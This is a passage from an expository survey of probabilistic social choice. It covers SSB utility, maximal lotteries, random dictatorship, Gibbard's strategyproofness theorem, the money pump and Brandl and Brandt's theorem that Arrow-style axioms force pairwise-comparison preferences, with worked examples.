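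The axioms of continuity, convexity and symmetry characterise these preferences. Symmetry is easiest to picture in the triangle of lotteries over three alternatives. There, the lotteries that a person considers exactly as good as a given one form a straight line, and symmetry requires all such lines either to be parallel or to meet at a single point, which may lie outside the triangle. Fishburn reasoned that *p* should be better than *q* to the same degree as *q* is worse than *p*, but admitted he was a bit uncertain whether this was a convention or a testable hypothesis. Without symmetry, a preference can be continuous and convex but rather odd. In Brandl and Brandt's example, someone prefers one lottery to another only when the first gives *a* a share above two-thirds and the second gives it a share below one-third, and is indifferent otherwise.

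Adding transitivity to the three axioms gives the weighted linear utility that Soo Hong Chew introduced in 1983. Each alternative has a utility and a positive weight, and a person ranks lotteries by average utility divided by average weight. The person in the table has preferences of this form, with utilities of 7, 5 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* and weights of 1, 6/7 and 1. Adding independence as well makes all the weights equal, which leaves expected utility, with φ(*p*, *q*) = *u*(*p*) − *u*(*q*). Brandl points out that continuity, convexity and independence together imply transitivity. So anyone who accepts the first two and wants to allow cycles has to give up independence too.

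### Maximal lotteries

In 1965, years before Fishburn's axioms, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras published a way to choose from a cycle, which Fishburn developed in 1984. It uses a game in which two players each name an alternative at the same time. If the first names *a* and the second names *b*, the first player's payoff is the majority margin of *a* over *b*, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that margin. For Condorcet's three voters, the game is rock, paper, scissors. Kreweras proposed that the group use an optimal strategy for this game as its lottery.

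If the players randomise according to *p* and *q*, the first player's average winnings are the expected majority margin of *p* over *q*. Each voter contributes to this margin the chance that *p* gives them the better of the two drawn alternatives, minus the chance that *q* does. Pairwise utilitarianism is the rule under which the collective prefers *p* to *q* whenever the expected margin is positive, and a maximal lottery is a best lottery under that rule. The majority margins form an SSB function because the margin of *b* over *a* is the negative of the margin of *a* over *b*.

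A maximal lottery always exists, by the minimax theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928. In any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player can guarantee average winnings of at least some number *v*, and the second can guarantee at least −*v*. Here the two players are in identical positions, so *v* = −*v* = 0. An optimal strategy therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery, so the collective prefers no other lottery to it. If one alternative beats every other by a majority, the lottery that gives it a share of 1 is maximal. The same argument proves that any SSB preference has a best lottery. Economists still rely on this argument, as in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026), where each person compares lotteries over the objects they might receive.

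To find a maximal lottery, one looks for shares *p*(*a*) that are not negative, add to 1, and satisfy one inequality for each alternative *b*:

Σ *p*(*a*) × (margin of *a* over *b*) ≥ 0, summing over all *a*.

It is enough to check single alternatives, because the expected margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the alternatives in it. The problem has one unknown and one linear inequality for each alternative, so a computer can solve it quickly by linear programming even when there are many.

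With three alternatives in a cycle, no computer is needed. Let *x* be the margin of *a* over *b*, *y* that of *b* over *c*, and *z* that of *c* over *a*, all positive. The three inequalities are

- against *a*: *z* *p*(*c*) − *x* *p*(*b*) ≥ 0;
- against *b*: *x* *p*(*a*) − *y* *p*(*c*) ≥ 0;
- against *c*: *y* *p*(*b*) − *z* *p*(*a*) ≥ 0.

No share can be zero. If *p*(*c*) were zero, for example, the first inequality would force *p*(*b*) to be zero too, and *a* on its own loses to *c*. Now multiply the left-hand sides by *p*(*a*), *p*(*b*) and *p*(*c*) and add them up. Everything cancels, so all three must be exactly zero. The only solution is

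*p*(*a*) : *p*(*b*) : *p*(*c*) = *y* : *z* : *x*.

Each alternative's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The three equations have a nonzero solution because any table of margins with an odd number *n* of rows has determinant zero. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives a one-line proof. Swapping the table's rows and columns changes the sign of every entry but leaves the determinant unchanged, so the determinant equals (−1)ⁿ times itself and must be zero.

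Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four proposals. 25 delegates rank the proposals *ABCD*, 20 rank them *BACD*, 45 *CADB* and 10 *DBCA*. *A* beats *B* by a margin of 40, *B* beats *C* by 10, and *C* beats *A* by 10. The formula gives *A* and *B* a share of 1/6 each and *C* a share of 2/3. *D* gets no share because this lottery beats it by an expected margin of 65, and withdrawing *D* would not change the lottery. *C* gets the largest share, even though its only win within the cycle is narrow, because *A* beats *B* so heavily that the lottery needs a large share of *C* to tie with *A*.

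For Condorcet's three voters all the margins are 1, so the maximal lottery gives each alternative probability one third. This lottery lost to ⅔*a* + ⅓*c* when people simply voted between the two. Expected margins reflect how much the move from *b* to *a* affects each voter. Persons 1 and 3 each move up one place and contribute 2/9 to the margin in favour of the change. Person 2 falls from first place to last and contributes 4/9 against it. The sum is zero, so the collective is indifferent between the two lotteries.

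### The money pump

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences dates from 1955. If you prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, and you start with *c*, you will pay a cent to exchange it for *b*, another to exchange *b* for *a*, and a third to exchange *a* for *c*. You then have *c* again but are three cents poorer, and your preferences would lead you to repeat the trades. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), most theorists conclude that violating transitivity would be irrational, though they name Fishburn as an exception.

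Fishburn replied that the money pump "applies transitive thinking to an intransitive world", since it assumes that preferences over money are transitive. This reply seems unconvincing, because you need only compare *c* directly with *c* minus three cents to see that the trades have harmed you, and someone with cyclic preferences over *a*, *b* and *c* can make that comparison.

A second reply is that the trader limits what you can choose. Brandl and Brandt note that the trader splits the options into pairs and never offers the mixtures. If you were offered all of them at once, you could take your best lottery and would have no reason to pay for anything else. Pavlo Blavatskyy argued similarly in 2006 that repeated choices from small sets should count as one choice from everything in them. This reply succeeds against a trader who charges for every exchange. However, if your cyclic preferences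 are equally strong, you are indifferent between your best lottery and *a*. Unless you foresee the trader's plan, the trader can then pay you a cent to take *a* and charge you more than that for going round the cycle.

A common reply is that anyone who foresees the exploitation can refuse to trade. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* modifies the trades so that refusing no longer helps. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) builds foresight into the definition of a money pump, which requires that otherwise rational people would, in some possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. His arguments assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects to this assumption, and someone who can make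 a plan and stick to it does escape exploitation.

The phrase "in some possible situation" covers a trader who offers only *a*, *b* and *c*, so the availability of mixtures elsewhere doesn't show that cyclic preferences are rational in general. It does show that they need not cause trouble for a group that can choose any mixture, which is all a defence of maximal lotteries requires. Even then, the group must keep to the result of its draw. If Condorcet's three voters draw *a* from their lottery, two of them would rather have *c*, and a chair who allows a new vote can start the cycle again. This problem arises only with chance, because a group that divides its time or money among the options makes no draw.

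It is disputed whether individuals actually have cyclic preferences. Brandl cites experiments in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, a pattern SSB utility can accommodate. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsider the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments and more than 20 other studies, and argue that unambiguous evidence of such cycles is lacking. The case for allowing collective cycles doesn't depend on whether individuals have them, because Condorcet's cycle arises from three people whose own rankings are transitive.

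### Harsanyi's condition no longer gives a sum

For expected utility, Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from the weak condition that the collective is indifferent whenever everyone is. Fishburn and William Gehrlein asked in *Aggregation Theory for SSB Utility Functionals* (1987) whether this condition also yields a weighted sum for SSB utilities, and Turunen-Red and Weymark took the question further in *Linear Aggregation of SSB Utility Functionals* (1999). Brandl and Brandt report that it does not, and that stronger versions of the Pareto condition are not enough either.

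Two people and three alternatives are enough for a counterexample. Person 1 considers *a* and *b* equally good and *c* worse. Person 2 considers *b* and *c* equally good and *a* worse. Both have expected-utility preferences, so person 1 cares only about the probability of *c* and person 2 only about the probability of *a*. They are both indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries are identical. Harsanyi's condition therefore doesn't restrict the collective preference, which may be any SSB preference, including one that cycles from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*.

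Full Pareto optimality excludes that cycle, because nobody prefers *a* to *b* and person 2 prefers *b* to *a*. But it allows a collective SSB function with φ(*b*, *c*) = 5, φ(*b*, *a*) = 3 and φ(*c*, *a*) = 1. This function is not a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, because in every such sum φ(*b*, *c*) equals φ(*b*, *a*) + φ(*a*, *c*), which here would be 3 − 1 = 2.

Harsanyi's proof relies on a coin toss between two lotteries giving everyone a utility halfway between their utilities for the two. This step fails for SSB utilities, which are assigned to pairs of lotteries. Given two pairs, there may be no third pair for which everyone's utility lies halfway between, and Pareto optimality then does not determine how the collective should weigh one person's preference against another's.

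## 1977 to the present: random dictatorship and maximal lotteries as voting rules

In the results so far, the collective has a preference between any two lotteries. To vote, a group only needs a rule that takes everyone's ranking of the alternatives and returns a single lottery, from which the group draws the winner. Axioms for such a rule concern the probability that each alternative wins. Economists have proved two theorems about these rules, one on dishonest voting and one modelled on Arrow's. In both, the only anonymous rule that satisfies the axioms is random dictatorship, which draws one individual at random and chooses that person's top alternative.

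### Gibbard's theorem on manipulation

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently, in 1973 and 1975, that if a voting rule uses no chance and has at least three possible winners, either it has a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard extended the question to rules that take rankings without ties and return lotteries. Such a rule is strategyproof if, for any utilities that fit a voter's true ranking, no false ranking gives that voter a higher expected utility than the true one.

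This is a strong requirement, because the ballot doesn't show the utilities. Suppose a voter ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, and could make *a* one per cent more likely by swapping *b* and *c* on the ballot. A voter who cares about almost nothing except *a* would swap them. If the swap made *a* less likely, a similar voter whose true ranking is *a*, *c*, *b* would gain by the opposite swap. So the probability of *a* can't depend on how the voter orders the alternatives below it. More generally, the total probability of a voter's top two, three or more alternatives must stay the same when the voter only reorders alternatives within that group or below it. Gibbard showed that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it has this property and moving an alternative up a ballot never makes it less likely to win.

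He then proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter's ballot counts and rules in which only two fixed alternatives can win. His examples include drawing a ballot from a hat, and drawing two alternatives from a hat and holding a majority vote between them. The second can elect an alternative that everyone ranks below a third. Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out that if an alternative must never win when everyone ranks another above it, only mixtures of dictatorships remain once there are three or more alternatives. The rules with two fixed alternatives drop out because everyone might prefer a third alternative to both. Anonymity then gives every voter the same chance of having their ballot drawn.

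Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* is more favourable, since drawing everyone with equal probability is fairer than having a fixed dictator, and economists use versions of the method to assign objects to people.

Random dictatorship ignores compromises. Suppose one person ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, another ranks *c* over *b* over *a*, and *b* has a utility of 0.9 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing a dictator gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Gibbard proved that if a strategyproof rule guarantees that no other lottery would be better for everyone, whatever their utilities, then it has a single fixed dictator. The two people could also get *b* by agreeing to rank it first, so random dictatorship prevents individuals, but not groups, from gaining by lying.

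Ties cause a further difficulty. The usual extension, random serial dictatorship, puts people in a random order. The first person narrows the alternatives down to their favourites, the second chooses among those, and so on. Consider four people who each have two favourites:

| | Tied for first | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *a*, *c* | *b* | *d* |
| Person 2 | *b*, *d* | *a* | *c* |
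| Person 3 | *a*, *d* | *b* | *c* |
| Person 4 | *b*, *c* | *a* | *d* |

Averaging over the possible orders gives *a* and *b* a probability of 1/3 each, and *c* and *d* 1/6 each. Everyone would prefer a coin toss between *a* and *b*, which keeps their even chance of a favourite and removes the risk of getting their last choice. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to weak preferences is both strategyproof and free of this kind of inefficiency.

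### Arrow's conditions on probabilities

Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, put Arrow's question in terms of probabilities. Their rules return a lottery for every profile of rankings and every feasible set of alternatives, and must meet three conditions:

- a probabilistic version of IIA, so that the lottery over a feasible set depends only on how people rank the alternatives in it;
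- ex post Pareto optimality, so that an alternative has no chance if everyone prefers another feasible one;
- regularity, so that making more alternatives feasible never raises the probability of one that was feasible already.

They found that weighted random dictatorship "almost completely" characterises the distribution of power under such rules. In *Note On Randomized Social Choice And Random Dictatorships*, Nandeibam (1994) writes that their theorem requires at least two more alternatives than individuals, and that strategyproofness can replace both this requirement and IIA. Sprumont (2025) credits Andrew McLennan with a related 1980 result based on unanimity and another probabilistic version of IIA.

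We can see where the dictators come from by assuming anonymity and returning to Condorcet's three voters. Let *w* be the probability that one person gets their way against the other two when only two alternatives are feasible. The three conditions imply that *w* is the same for every pair. Only person 1 prefers *a* to *c*, so *a* has probability *w* in a choice between those two, and by regularity it has at most *w* when *b* is feasible too. Similarly, *b* and *c* have at most *w* each. The three probabilities add to 1, so *w* is at least 1/3.

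Suppose we now add an alternative *d*, which person 1 ranks just below *a* and the others rank first. Everyone prefers *d* to *b* and *c*, so only *a* and *d* can win, and regularity implies that *a* wins with probability *w*, as it would against *d* alone. Removing *d* can't make *a* less likely to win, so *a* wins with probability at least *w* when the choice is among *a*, *b* and *c*. By IIA, this is true wherever people rank *d*, and we can repeat the argument for *b* and *c*. The three probabilities sum to 1, so *w* is also at most 1/3. One person opposed by two others therefore gets their way with probability 1/3, as under random dictatorship.

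Maximal lotteries fail regularity in the same example. When only *a* and *b* are feasible, two of the three voters prefer *a*, so *a* wins for certain. When *c* becomes feasible, *b*'s probability rises from 0 to 1/3. Maximal lotteries still satisfy contraction, Sen's condition on choices from smaller sets. Contraction doesn't apply in this example because the options are lotteries, and the equal lottery over *a*, *b* and *c* is not available without *c*.

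Regularity is an appealing version of Arrow's idea if we think of *b* as a candidate who should not benefit when a rival enters. But the majority for *a* over *b* is a weaker reason to choose *a* once *a* loses to *c*, and regularity prevents a rule from taking this into account. Arrow-style axioms can therefore single out an anonymous rule only after we decide whether to apply them to choice probabilities or to collective preferences over lotteries.

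### Merging electorates and adding near-identical alternatives

Brandl and Brandt use an example with 14 voters to show how much depends on the voting rule.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, *e* |
| 4 | *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* |
| 3 | *d*, *c*, *b*, *e*, *a* |
| 2 | *b*, *d*, *e*, *c*, *a* |

Counting first choices elects *a*, and the Borda rule elects *b*. A runoff between the two alternatives with the most first choices elects *e*, and repeatedly eliminating the alternative with the fewest first choices elects *d*. But *c* beats each of the others in a majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery gives *c* a probability of 1, while random dictatorship gives it 0 because nobody ranks it first.

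A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (*Econometrica*, 2016), Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig argued for maximal lotteries using two other axioms, without assuming Condorcet-consistency.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Otherwise, dividing the voters into districts could change the result even when all the districts agree. The equal lottery, which is maximal for Condorcet's three voters, is also maximal for three voters with the opposite rankings. If all six vote together, every majority margin is zero, so the equal lottery is still maximal, but so is every other lottery. This is why the axiom doesn't require the combined electorate to choose only the lotteries that both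 parts chose. In general, expected margins add up across electorates, so a lottery that doesn't lose to any other in either electorate doesn't lose to any other when the two are combined.

Composition-consistency concerns near-identical alternatives, or clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. Suppose that in Condorcet's example *b* is a plan for a library, and someone proposes a second design, *b*′:

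- person 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *b*′, *c*;
- person 2 ranks *b*′, *b*, *c*, *a*;
- person 3 ranks *c*, *a*, *b*, *b*′.

A weaker axiom, cloning-consistency, requires the probabilities of *a* and *c* to stay the same. Under the Borda rule, *a*, *b* and *c* previously tied with 3 points each, but now *a* and *b* have 5 points and *c* has only 4. A supporter of *a* could therefore eliminate *c* by proposing another library. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries both leave *a* and *c* with probability 1/3 each.

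Composition-consistency also requires the clones to share their probability in the same proportions as if they were the only alternatives. Two of the three voters prefer *b* to *b*′, so the maximal lottery gives *b* probability 1 when the two designs are the only alternatives, and all of the library's 1/3 in the full choice. Random dictatorship splits the probability two to one in favour of *b* when the designs are the only alternatives, but in the full choice it gives the whole 1/3 to *b*′, because person 2 is the only one who ranks a library first and prefers *b*′.

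No rule without chance that usually produces a clear winner can satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. With lotteries, the two axioms characterise maximal lotteries, assuming also continuity, that ties between lotteries are rare, and that a lone voter choosing between two alternatives gets the preferred one. Neither main axiom is redundant, since random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing each majority margin before computing the lottery gives a rule that satisfies composition-consistency but violates population-consistency.

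The original proof worked with fractions of an electorate instead of individual voters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to electorates with a finite number of voters and shows that it requires an infinite supply of potential alternatives. If the supply is finite but contains at least five alternatives, another rule satisfies both axioms and sometimes also returns lotteries that are not maximal, although the result still holds approximately. This is a limitation for a committee with a fixed list of options, but the axiom about clones is mainly of interest when people can propose new options.

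### Taking part and voting honestly

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by not voting. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer showed that maximal lotteries avoid this problem in the sense that when a group joins the electorate, its members' total gain is never negative. Each member's gain is, as in pairwise utilitarianism, the probability that the new lottery's outcome is better for them than the old one's, minus the probability that it is worse.

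To see why, let *q* be the lottery chosen without the group and *p* the lottery chosen with it. The expected margin of *p* over *q* was at most zero before the group joined, because *q* was maximal, and is at least zero afterward, because *p* is maximal. The group's votes account for the whole difference, so its members' gains add up to at least zero.

Random dictatorship fails this test. Suppose ten voters rank *b* first, and three newcomers join, each with a different favourite and *b* second. Random dictatorship then moves probability 3/13 from *b* to the three favourites. Each newcomer gets their own favourite with probability 1/13 and something worse than *b* with probability 2/13.

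Brandl and colleagues also proved a converse. If a rule is Condorcet-consistent, satisfies this participation condition and gives the same result when the whole electorate is duplicated, it must return maximal lotteries. The condition adds up gains in the same units as the rule, which makes this result less surprising. A weaker condition requires only that no group can, by staying away, get a result that is better for every member whatever their utilities. Many other rules satisfy that, including one that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all the alternatives with equal probability.

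The choice of units also matters to a single voter. Suppose nine voters are split equally among Condorcet's three rankings, and a tenth prefers *a* to *b* to *c*. The table gives the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order.

| The tenth voter | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| stays at home | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| votes *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
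| votes *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |

Under maximal lotteries, an honest vote is as likely to give this voter something better as something worse. But if the voter's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, voting honestly lowers their expected utility from 0.63 to 0.58. *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice* (2016) distinguishes three grades of participation. In terms of expected utility, maximal lotteries reach only the lowest, which rules out cases where abstaining is better for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking. Random dictatorship reaches the highest, because each additional voter has some chance of being drawn and so gains unless their favourite was already certain to win. According to *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017), no deterministic rule can reach that grade.

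The last row of the table shows a more serious problem for maximal lotteries. By falsely ranking *b* above *a*, the tenth voter makes *a* more likely and *c* less likely than with an honest vote. Everyone who ranks *a* over *b* over *c* would prefer this result, whatever their utilities. The probability of *c* increases with *a*'s margin over *b*, so the voter reduces it by narrowing that margin. The same example shows that moving *a* up a ballot can reduce its chance of winning.

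Gibbard's theorem already implied that such an example exists. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategyproof rule always chooses the Condorcet winner, and they ask how much probability such a rule can guarantee it instead. Gibbard's majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives guarantees it 2/*m* when there are *m* alternatives, since that is the chance that it is one of the two drawn.

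However, maximal lotteries are harder to manipulate when there is a Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a 2013 result by Peyre that manipulation is then impossible. This is true for individuals who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better alternative, but not for everyone with expected-utility preferences. Suppose Condorcet's second voter really ranks *b* over *a* over *c*, which makes *a* the Condorcet winner. By claiming to rank *c* above *a*, this voter restores the cycle and gets the equal lottery instead of *a* for certain. The voter is better off if *a*'s utility is below the midpoint between *b*'s and *c*'s.

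The next table compares the two rules when nobody's ranking contains ties, except in the last row.

| Condition | Random dictatorship | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative never wins if everyone prefers another | yes | yes |
| No other lottery is better for everyone, whatever their utilities | yes | yes |
| Probabilistic IIA | yes | yes |
| Regularity | yes | no |
| Strategyproofness | yes | no |
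| Population-consistency | yes | yes |
| Cloning-consistency | yes | yes |
| Composition-consistency | no | yes |
| Condorcet-consistency | no | yes |
| Voting never lowers a voter's expected utility | yes | no |
| A group's pairwise gains from voting never add up to a loss | no | yes |
| The rule applies unchanged to rankings with ties | no | yes |

### How much is left to chance

Maximal lotteries involve chance only when there is no Condorcet winner or when some majority votes are tied. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports simulations that Brandt and Seedig ran in 2014. With 15 voters and a spatial model of preferences common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of cases with three alternatives and in 59 per cent with 50 alternatives. Under several such models with up to 30 alternatives, the maximal lottery gave positive probability to fewer than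 four alternatives on average. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. Random dictatorship, by contrast, gives every alternative some chance in almost all elections, because an alternative needs only one voter to rank it first.

An average below four doesn't mean that the remaining lotteries are close to certain, and even a rare draw may be unacceptable for an important decision. In 1992, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover thought that nothing could be fairer than the chance in maximal lotteries, but that one would have to consult the public, and perhaps educate it, before using them. Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen recommended them for practical use in 2010.

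Less randomness is not always better. If 51 people prefer *a* and 49 prefer *b*, the maximal lottery chooses *a* for certain, while random dictatorship gives *b* a 49 per cent chance. Fishburn and Gehrlein found in 1977 that majority rule gives voters more satisfaction on average than random dictatorship's proportional chances. But if the same 100 people face the same choice every week, maximal lotteries never give the 49 their choice, while random dictatorship does so in about half the weeks. With weekly votes, random dictatorship would also choose an alternative that one voter ranks first and the other 99 rank last about once every two years.

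## The first theorem of 2020: which individual preferences the axioms allow

Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries require only a ranking from each voter. Arrow's axioms for collective preferences over lotteries also refer to how each individual compares one lottery with another, which may differ between two people with the same ranking. Pairwise utilitarianism assumes that everyone prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better alternative. Brandl and Brandt showed that this is the only assumption Arrow's axioms allow if a rule must treat everyone alike and the range of possible preferences is reasonably wide.

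### Preferring the more likely winner

Draw one alternative from the lottery *p* and, independently, another from *q*. A person with pairwise comparison (PC) preferences prefers *p* to *q* exactly when

Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*b*) > Σ *q*(*a*) *p*(*b*),

where both sums run over all pairs in which the person prefers *a* to *b*. The left side is the probability that *p* gives the better alternative, and the right side is the probability that *q* does. In terms of SSB utility, φ(*a*, *b*) is 1 if the person prefers *a*, −1 if they prefer *b*, and 0 if they are indifferent, so φ(*p*, *q*) is the left side minus the right.

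Consider someone who ranks *a* over *b* over *c* over *d*. The lottery ⅔*a* + ⅓*c* gives something better than *b* with probability 2/3 and something worse with probability 1/3, so this person prefers it to *b*. The lottery ½*a* + ½*d* is as likely to give something better than *c* as something worse, so they are indifferent between it and *c*. Their ranking alone determines every comparison between lotteries.

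With three alternatives, ranked *a* over *b* over *c*, PC preferences are transitive. They rank lotteries by the probability of avoiding the worst alternative divided by the probability of not getting the best, (1 − *p*(*c*)) / (1 − *p*(*a*)), and the lottery that gives *a* for certain ranks highest. With four ranked alternatives, PC preferences can be cyclic. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described this paradox in 1959, and Brandl and Brandt illustrate it with three lotteries.

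| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *q* | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| *r* | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

- *p* against *q*: *c* is better than *d* and worse than *a*, so φ(*p*, *q*) = 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5.
- *q* against *r*: *q* does better whenever it gives *a*, and worse when it gives *d* and *r* gives *b*, so φ(*q*, *r*) = 2/5 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 1/25.
- *r* against *p*: *b* is better than *c* and *d* is worse, so φ(*r*, *p*) = 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5.

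This person therefore prefers *p* to *q*, *q* to *r*, and *r* to *p*, even though their ranking of the alternatives is transitive. If every lottery is available, they still have a best option, which is getting *a* for certain.

Preferences like these make sense when only winning matters. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna 2018) gives the example of a reward for choosing the portfolio that does best over the next year. One portfolio pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, another pays $3 million for certain, and a third pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The first beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 5/9. Someone who wants the reward and is offered two portfolios at a time should therefore choose in a cycle.

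### The theorem and its conditions

The domain is the set of preferences that an individual may have. In Arrow's theorem it contains every ranking. Here it is again the same for everyone, but it consists of preferences over lotteries that are continuous, convex and symmetric, so SSB utility can represent them. The collective preference must also be of this kind. Brandl and Brandt call a domain rich if it meets four conditions:

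- If we rename the alternatives in an allowed preference, the result is also allowed.
- Complete indifference is allowed.
- The reverse of an allowed preference is allowed.
- For any allowed preference and any set of up to four alternatives that leaves at least one out, there is an allowed preference that agrees with it on those alternatives and places another alternative below all of them.

The first condition prevents the domain from favouring certain alternatives. The fourth lets us build rankings by adding alternatives at the bottom. Starting from complete indifference, we get a preference for *a* over *b*, then one with *c* below both, and so on. A rich domain therefore contains a preference for every ranking of up to five alternatives, but possibly only one for each. The sets of all expected-utility preferences, all SSB preferences and all PC preferences are each rich.

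Their Theorem 1 applies when there are at least four alternatives and the domain is rich. If some anonymous social welfare function satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA, then every preference in the domain is a PC preference.

The theorem shows only that the axioms conflict if people may have preferences other than PC preferences, not that people actually have PC preferences. The conflict arises even if the collective preference can be cyclic, which extends the earlier impossibility results for expected utility. Giving up transitivity for the group is therefore not enough if individuals' preferences over lotteries must remain transitive. A rich domain must include someone who ranks four alternatives strictly, and if this person has PC preferences, those preferences contain Steinhaus and Trybula's cycle.

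### How the axioms exclude other preferences

The proof relies on Fishburn and Gehrlein's 1987 result that if we know which pairs of lotteries someone is indifferent between, we know their whole preference except for its direction. Suppose person 1 has some preference, person 2 has the exact reverse, and everyone else is completely indifferent. Whenever person 1 is indifferent between two lotteries, so is everyone, and by Pareto optimality so is the collective. The collective preference must therefore be person 1's, person 2's or complete indifference.

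If person 1 gets their way between *a* and *b*, the social ranking must match person 1's, so they get their way on every other pair. We can repeat this argument with other rankings and use IIA to show that person 1 wins every dispute with person 2 over two alternatives when everyone else is indifferent. This resembles the step in Arrow's proof that extends power over one pair to all the others.

Anonymity rules this out. If the two people swap preferences, person 1 now prefers *b* to *a* and should still win, which would make *b* collectively better. But anonymity requires the collective to still prefer *a*. Every dispute of this kind must therefore end in a tie.

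Now suppose the domain contains two different preferences with the same ranking, such as those from an earlier example with utilities (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0) for (*a*, *b*, *c*). Suppose also that person 1 has the first preference, person 2 has the reverse of the second, and everyone else is indifferent.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | even chance of *a* and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
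| Person 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two disagree about every pair of alternatives, so the collective is indifferent among *a*, *b* and *c*. By convexity it is also indifferent among all lotteries over them. But both people prefer *b* to the even chance, so Pareto optimality requires the collective to prefer *b* too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any two preferences that agree on the alternatives but not on lotteries, because when we reverse one of them, there is always a pair of lotteries on which one person has a strict preference and the other doesn't object. A person's ranking of the alternatives must therefore fully determine how they compare lotteries.

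The remaining step is to find which preference over lotteries goes with a given ranking. If someone ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, reversing their preference gives the ranking *c*, *b*, *a*, and so does exchanging the names of *a* and *c*. Since only one preference can go with that ranking, both operations must give the same preference over lotteries. This requires *b* to be exactly as good as an even chance of *a* and *c*, so φ(*a*, *b*) = φ(*b*, *c*).

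Expected utility with equally spaced utilities, such as 1, ½ and 0, still passes this test. It fails once we add a fourth alternative, *d*, below the others. The same result gives φ(*a*, *c*) = φ(*c*, *d*) when applied to *a*, *c* and *d*, and φ(*b*, *c*) = φ(*c*, *d*) when applied to *b*, *c* and *d*. With expected utility, *c* would have to be halfway between *a* and *d* and also halfway between *b* and *d*, which would make *a* and *b* equally good. SSB utility avoids this contradiction because it allows φ(*a*, *c*) = φ(*b*, *c*) = φ(*a*, *b*). Similar arguments deal with ties and show that φ has the same size for every strict preference between two alternatives. Rescaling it to 1 gives PC preferences.

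### Anonymity and the fourth alternative

The proof uses anonymity only to find a profile in which someone strictly prefers one alternative to another and the collective is indifferent between them. Excluding dictators is not enough to guarantee that such a profile exists, as Brandl and Brandt show with a counterexample for three people and four alternatives. In their example, people may have either PC preferences or preferences in which φ is 1 + ε for the best alternative against the worst and 1 for every other pair, with ε less than 1/4. The sum 2φ₁ + 3φ₂ + 4φ₃ represents the collective preferences. Nobody is a dictator, because any two people together outweigh the third.

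This rule satisfies the axioms even though some people's preferences vary slightly in intensity. No matter how people divide over two alternatives, the weights 2, 3 and 4 put one side ahead by at least 1, and ε is too small to change which side wins. The closest case is 5 against 4(1 + ε). With equal weights, one person's preference for *a* over *d* could exactly cancel another's preference for *d* over *a*. If the first person then came to regard *a* and *d* as the two extremes, the sum would rise from 0 to ε. Opinions about *b* and *c* would have broken the tie, which IIA forbids. So the theorem excludes even the smallest differences in intensity because a rule that treats people equally must produce exact ties.

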